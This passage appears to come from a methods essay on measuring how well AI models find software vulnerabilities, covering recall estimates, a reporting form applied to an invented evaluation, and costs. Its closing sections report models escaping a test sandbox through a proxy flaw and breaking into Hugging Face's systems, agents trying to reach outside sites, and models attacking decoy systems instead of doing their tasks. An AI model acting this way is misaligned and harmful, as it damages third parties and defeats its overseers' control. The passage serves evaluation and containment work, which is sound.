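Testers can't know how many flaws a scan of live code missed, but other people will find some of them later. The procedure is to save the exact version and the model's reports, then collect the vulnerabilities that other people subsequently find in that version. A judge decides which of them the model had also reported:

estimated recall = later discoveries that the model had reported ÷ all later discoveries

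This estimate is biased low if the testers tell maintainers about the model's findings. The maintainers repair those flaws and nobody else rediscovers them, so the flaws the model caught are missing from the later list.

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem, and the wait, by running the models in September 2026 on a Windows version from December 2025. By then, Microsoft's updates had fixed 228 vulnerabilities in the chosen components, 171 of them after all the models' published training cutoffs. Together the models found 58 of the 228, a recall of 25 per cent, and GPT-6 Sol alone found 37, or 16 per cent. A flaw counted as found if Microsoft's fix stopped the model's test program from working, so these figures may include a few coincidences.

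The list of later discoveries is incomplete, since the models also found 70 distinct flaws that still crashed the September version of Windows. Flaws that nobody has found yet are probably harder to find than those on the list, so true recall is likely lower than the estimate. The estimate can also be too high if later finders use similar models, because similar models tend to find the same flaws.

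The same method puts an upper limit on the recall of the May 2026 curl scan. Other people later found about 45 vulnerabilities in nearly the same version. If the scan reported none of them, even as ordinary bugs, the formula for zero successes gives a recall of at most about 6 per cent on such flaws.

### A reporting form

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a medical reporting standard, lists 30 items that a study of diagnostic accuracy should report. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* identifies several that are specific to such studies, including the test's intended use, the reference standard, the cut-off for a positive result, whether the people reading the results were blinded, and how the researchers handled missing data. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* explains that a flow diagram shows how many patients took part at each stage and why others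 dropped out. For a vulnerability search, a similar diagram would track each candidate from when the model first flags it to the final verdict.

The form below applies these items to an invented evaluation. The numbers in the last column are those of the matching STARD items.

| Part | Entry | STARD |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Add safeguards to Model M before release unless the upper bound on hardened targets is below 5% | 3 |
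| Population | 400 widely used programs on a published list | 6 |
| Selection | 100 drawn at random within groups; 10 would not build, leaving 90 | 9 |
| Groups, fixed before any run | 20 soft, 20 medium, 50 hardened | |
| Version | Latest release on one date, after the training cutoff | |
| Effort | Four attempts per target at $200 each; source code and standard tools; no hints; $72,000 in total | |
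| Success | At least one reproduced vulnerability that judges rate high or critical | 12 |
| Judges | Three hired experts; majority vote under a written rule | 10b |
| Blinding | Judges know neither the model nor the group | 13 |
| Stopping | Each attempt ends when its money runs out; no targets added later | |
| Candidates | 640, of which 40 were duplicates; 220 had a reproducer and 380 did not | |
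| Checked | All 220 with a reproducer; a random 76 of the other 380 | 16 |
| Verdicts, with reproducer | 88 vulnerabilities, 110 ordinary bugs, 22 not defects | |
| Verdicts, without reproducer | 4 vulnerabilities in 76, so about 20 in all 380 | |
| Success by group, 95% interval | Soft 12 of 20 (36–81%); medium 4 of 20 (6–44%); hardened 1 of 50 (0–11%) | 24 |
| Average | 13%, with weights of 10/30/60 | |
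| Planted flaws found | 45 of 60 (75%) | |
| False alarms | 12 of 60 patched twins; 3 of 300 ordinary functions | |
| Later discoveries | In six-month-old versions, 14 of 70 flaws disclosed since the training cutoff (20%) | |
| Result | Upper bound on hardened targets 9%; add safeguards | |

Precision in this example is 40 per cent for reports with a reproducer and about 18 per cent for all 600 distinct candidates. Nobody could have calculated the second figure if the testers had published only confirmed findings. The model caught 75 per cent of the planted flaws but only 20 per cent of those discovered later, which suggests that the planted ones were too easy. The model broke one hardened program. If the testers had moved that program to the medium group, the upper bound would have dropped from 9 to 6 per cent.

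A reporting form doesn't guarantee complete reports. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* reviews 74 studies of emergency ultrasound, which reported an average of 19.7 of the guidelines' 30 items. Only five mentioned following STARD.

### Objections and practical limits

Kim and colleagues spent about $360 per target for GPT-6 Sol. At that price, searching 59 targets would cost about $21,000, which a large developer could afford. Judging the reports may cost more. In the invented evaluation, three judges who each spent an hour on each of 296 reports would need 888 hours, so judging would cost more than the $72,000 search at any wage above about $81 an hour. Testers could use two judges and call a third only when they disagree. If they disagreed on one report in ten, the total would fall to about 620 hours.

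There may be fewer than 59 browsers, operating systems and similar programs that count as hardened. If the whole population is small, however, the tester needs a smaller sample. For example, if there are only 40 hardened programs and a model fails on 31 chosen at random, the tester can conclude with the same 95 per cent confidence that the model can break at most one of the 40, or 2.5 per cent. That conclusion applies only to those 40 programs in their current versions.

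Difficulty groups are subjective. Reasonable people will disagree about where "medium" ends, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is little consensus on best practice in security. Testers can publish the evidence behind each placement and recalculate the results with the disputed targets in the next group up or down. If this changes the decision, the report should state that the decision depends on the grouping.

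Independent judges can reduce the burden on maintainers by filtering the findings before any maintainer sees them. Testing old versions reduces the number of reports further, because some flaws may already be fixed. In Kim and colleagues' main test, only 110 of 248 findings still worked on the newest version. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 5 to 26 per cent of reports sent in bulk, and 58 to 94 per cent of those from programmes that selected their reports carefully. The programmes also differed in their targets and in the severity of the flaws, so selection may explain only part of the gap.

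Testers who find unknown flaws can't publish the details until maintainers have had time to fix them, which conflicts with reporting every candidate. In the meantime, they can publish digital fingerprints of the details. Anthropic's fingerprints cover the code version, the location of the flaw and the severity ratings at the time, so the company can't change any of these later without detection. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* instead uses anonymous labels for groups of weaknesses and reports the real counts beside them. This lets outsiders check the arithmetic, but they can't easily repeat the experiment.

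A model that can exploit hardened software may also be able to escape the test environment. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. CADE reports that one of the company's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

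Kim and colleagues gave their agents no network access except to the model's provider, and created new virtual machines for every run. Some agents tried to reach outside sites, including Microsoft's security advisories, and failed. Isolation protected the result as well as other people's computers, because an agent that had read the advisories could have reported flaws it did not find itself.

Testers can also measure a model's tendency to escape before they give it a harder test. OpenAI set up decoy systems around difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether models attacked the decoys instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56 per cent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's true rate. Strict isolation may also make a test underestimate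 what a model could do, because a real attacker's model would have internet access.
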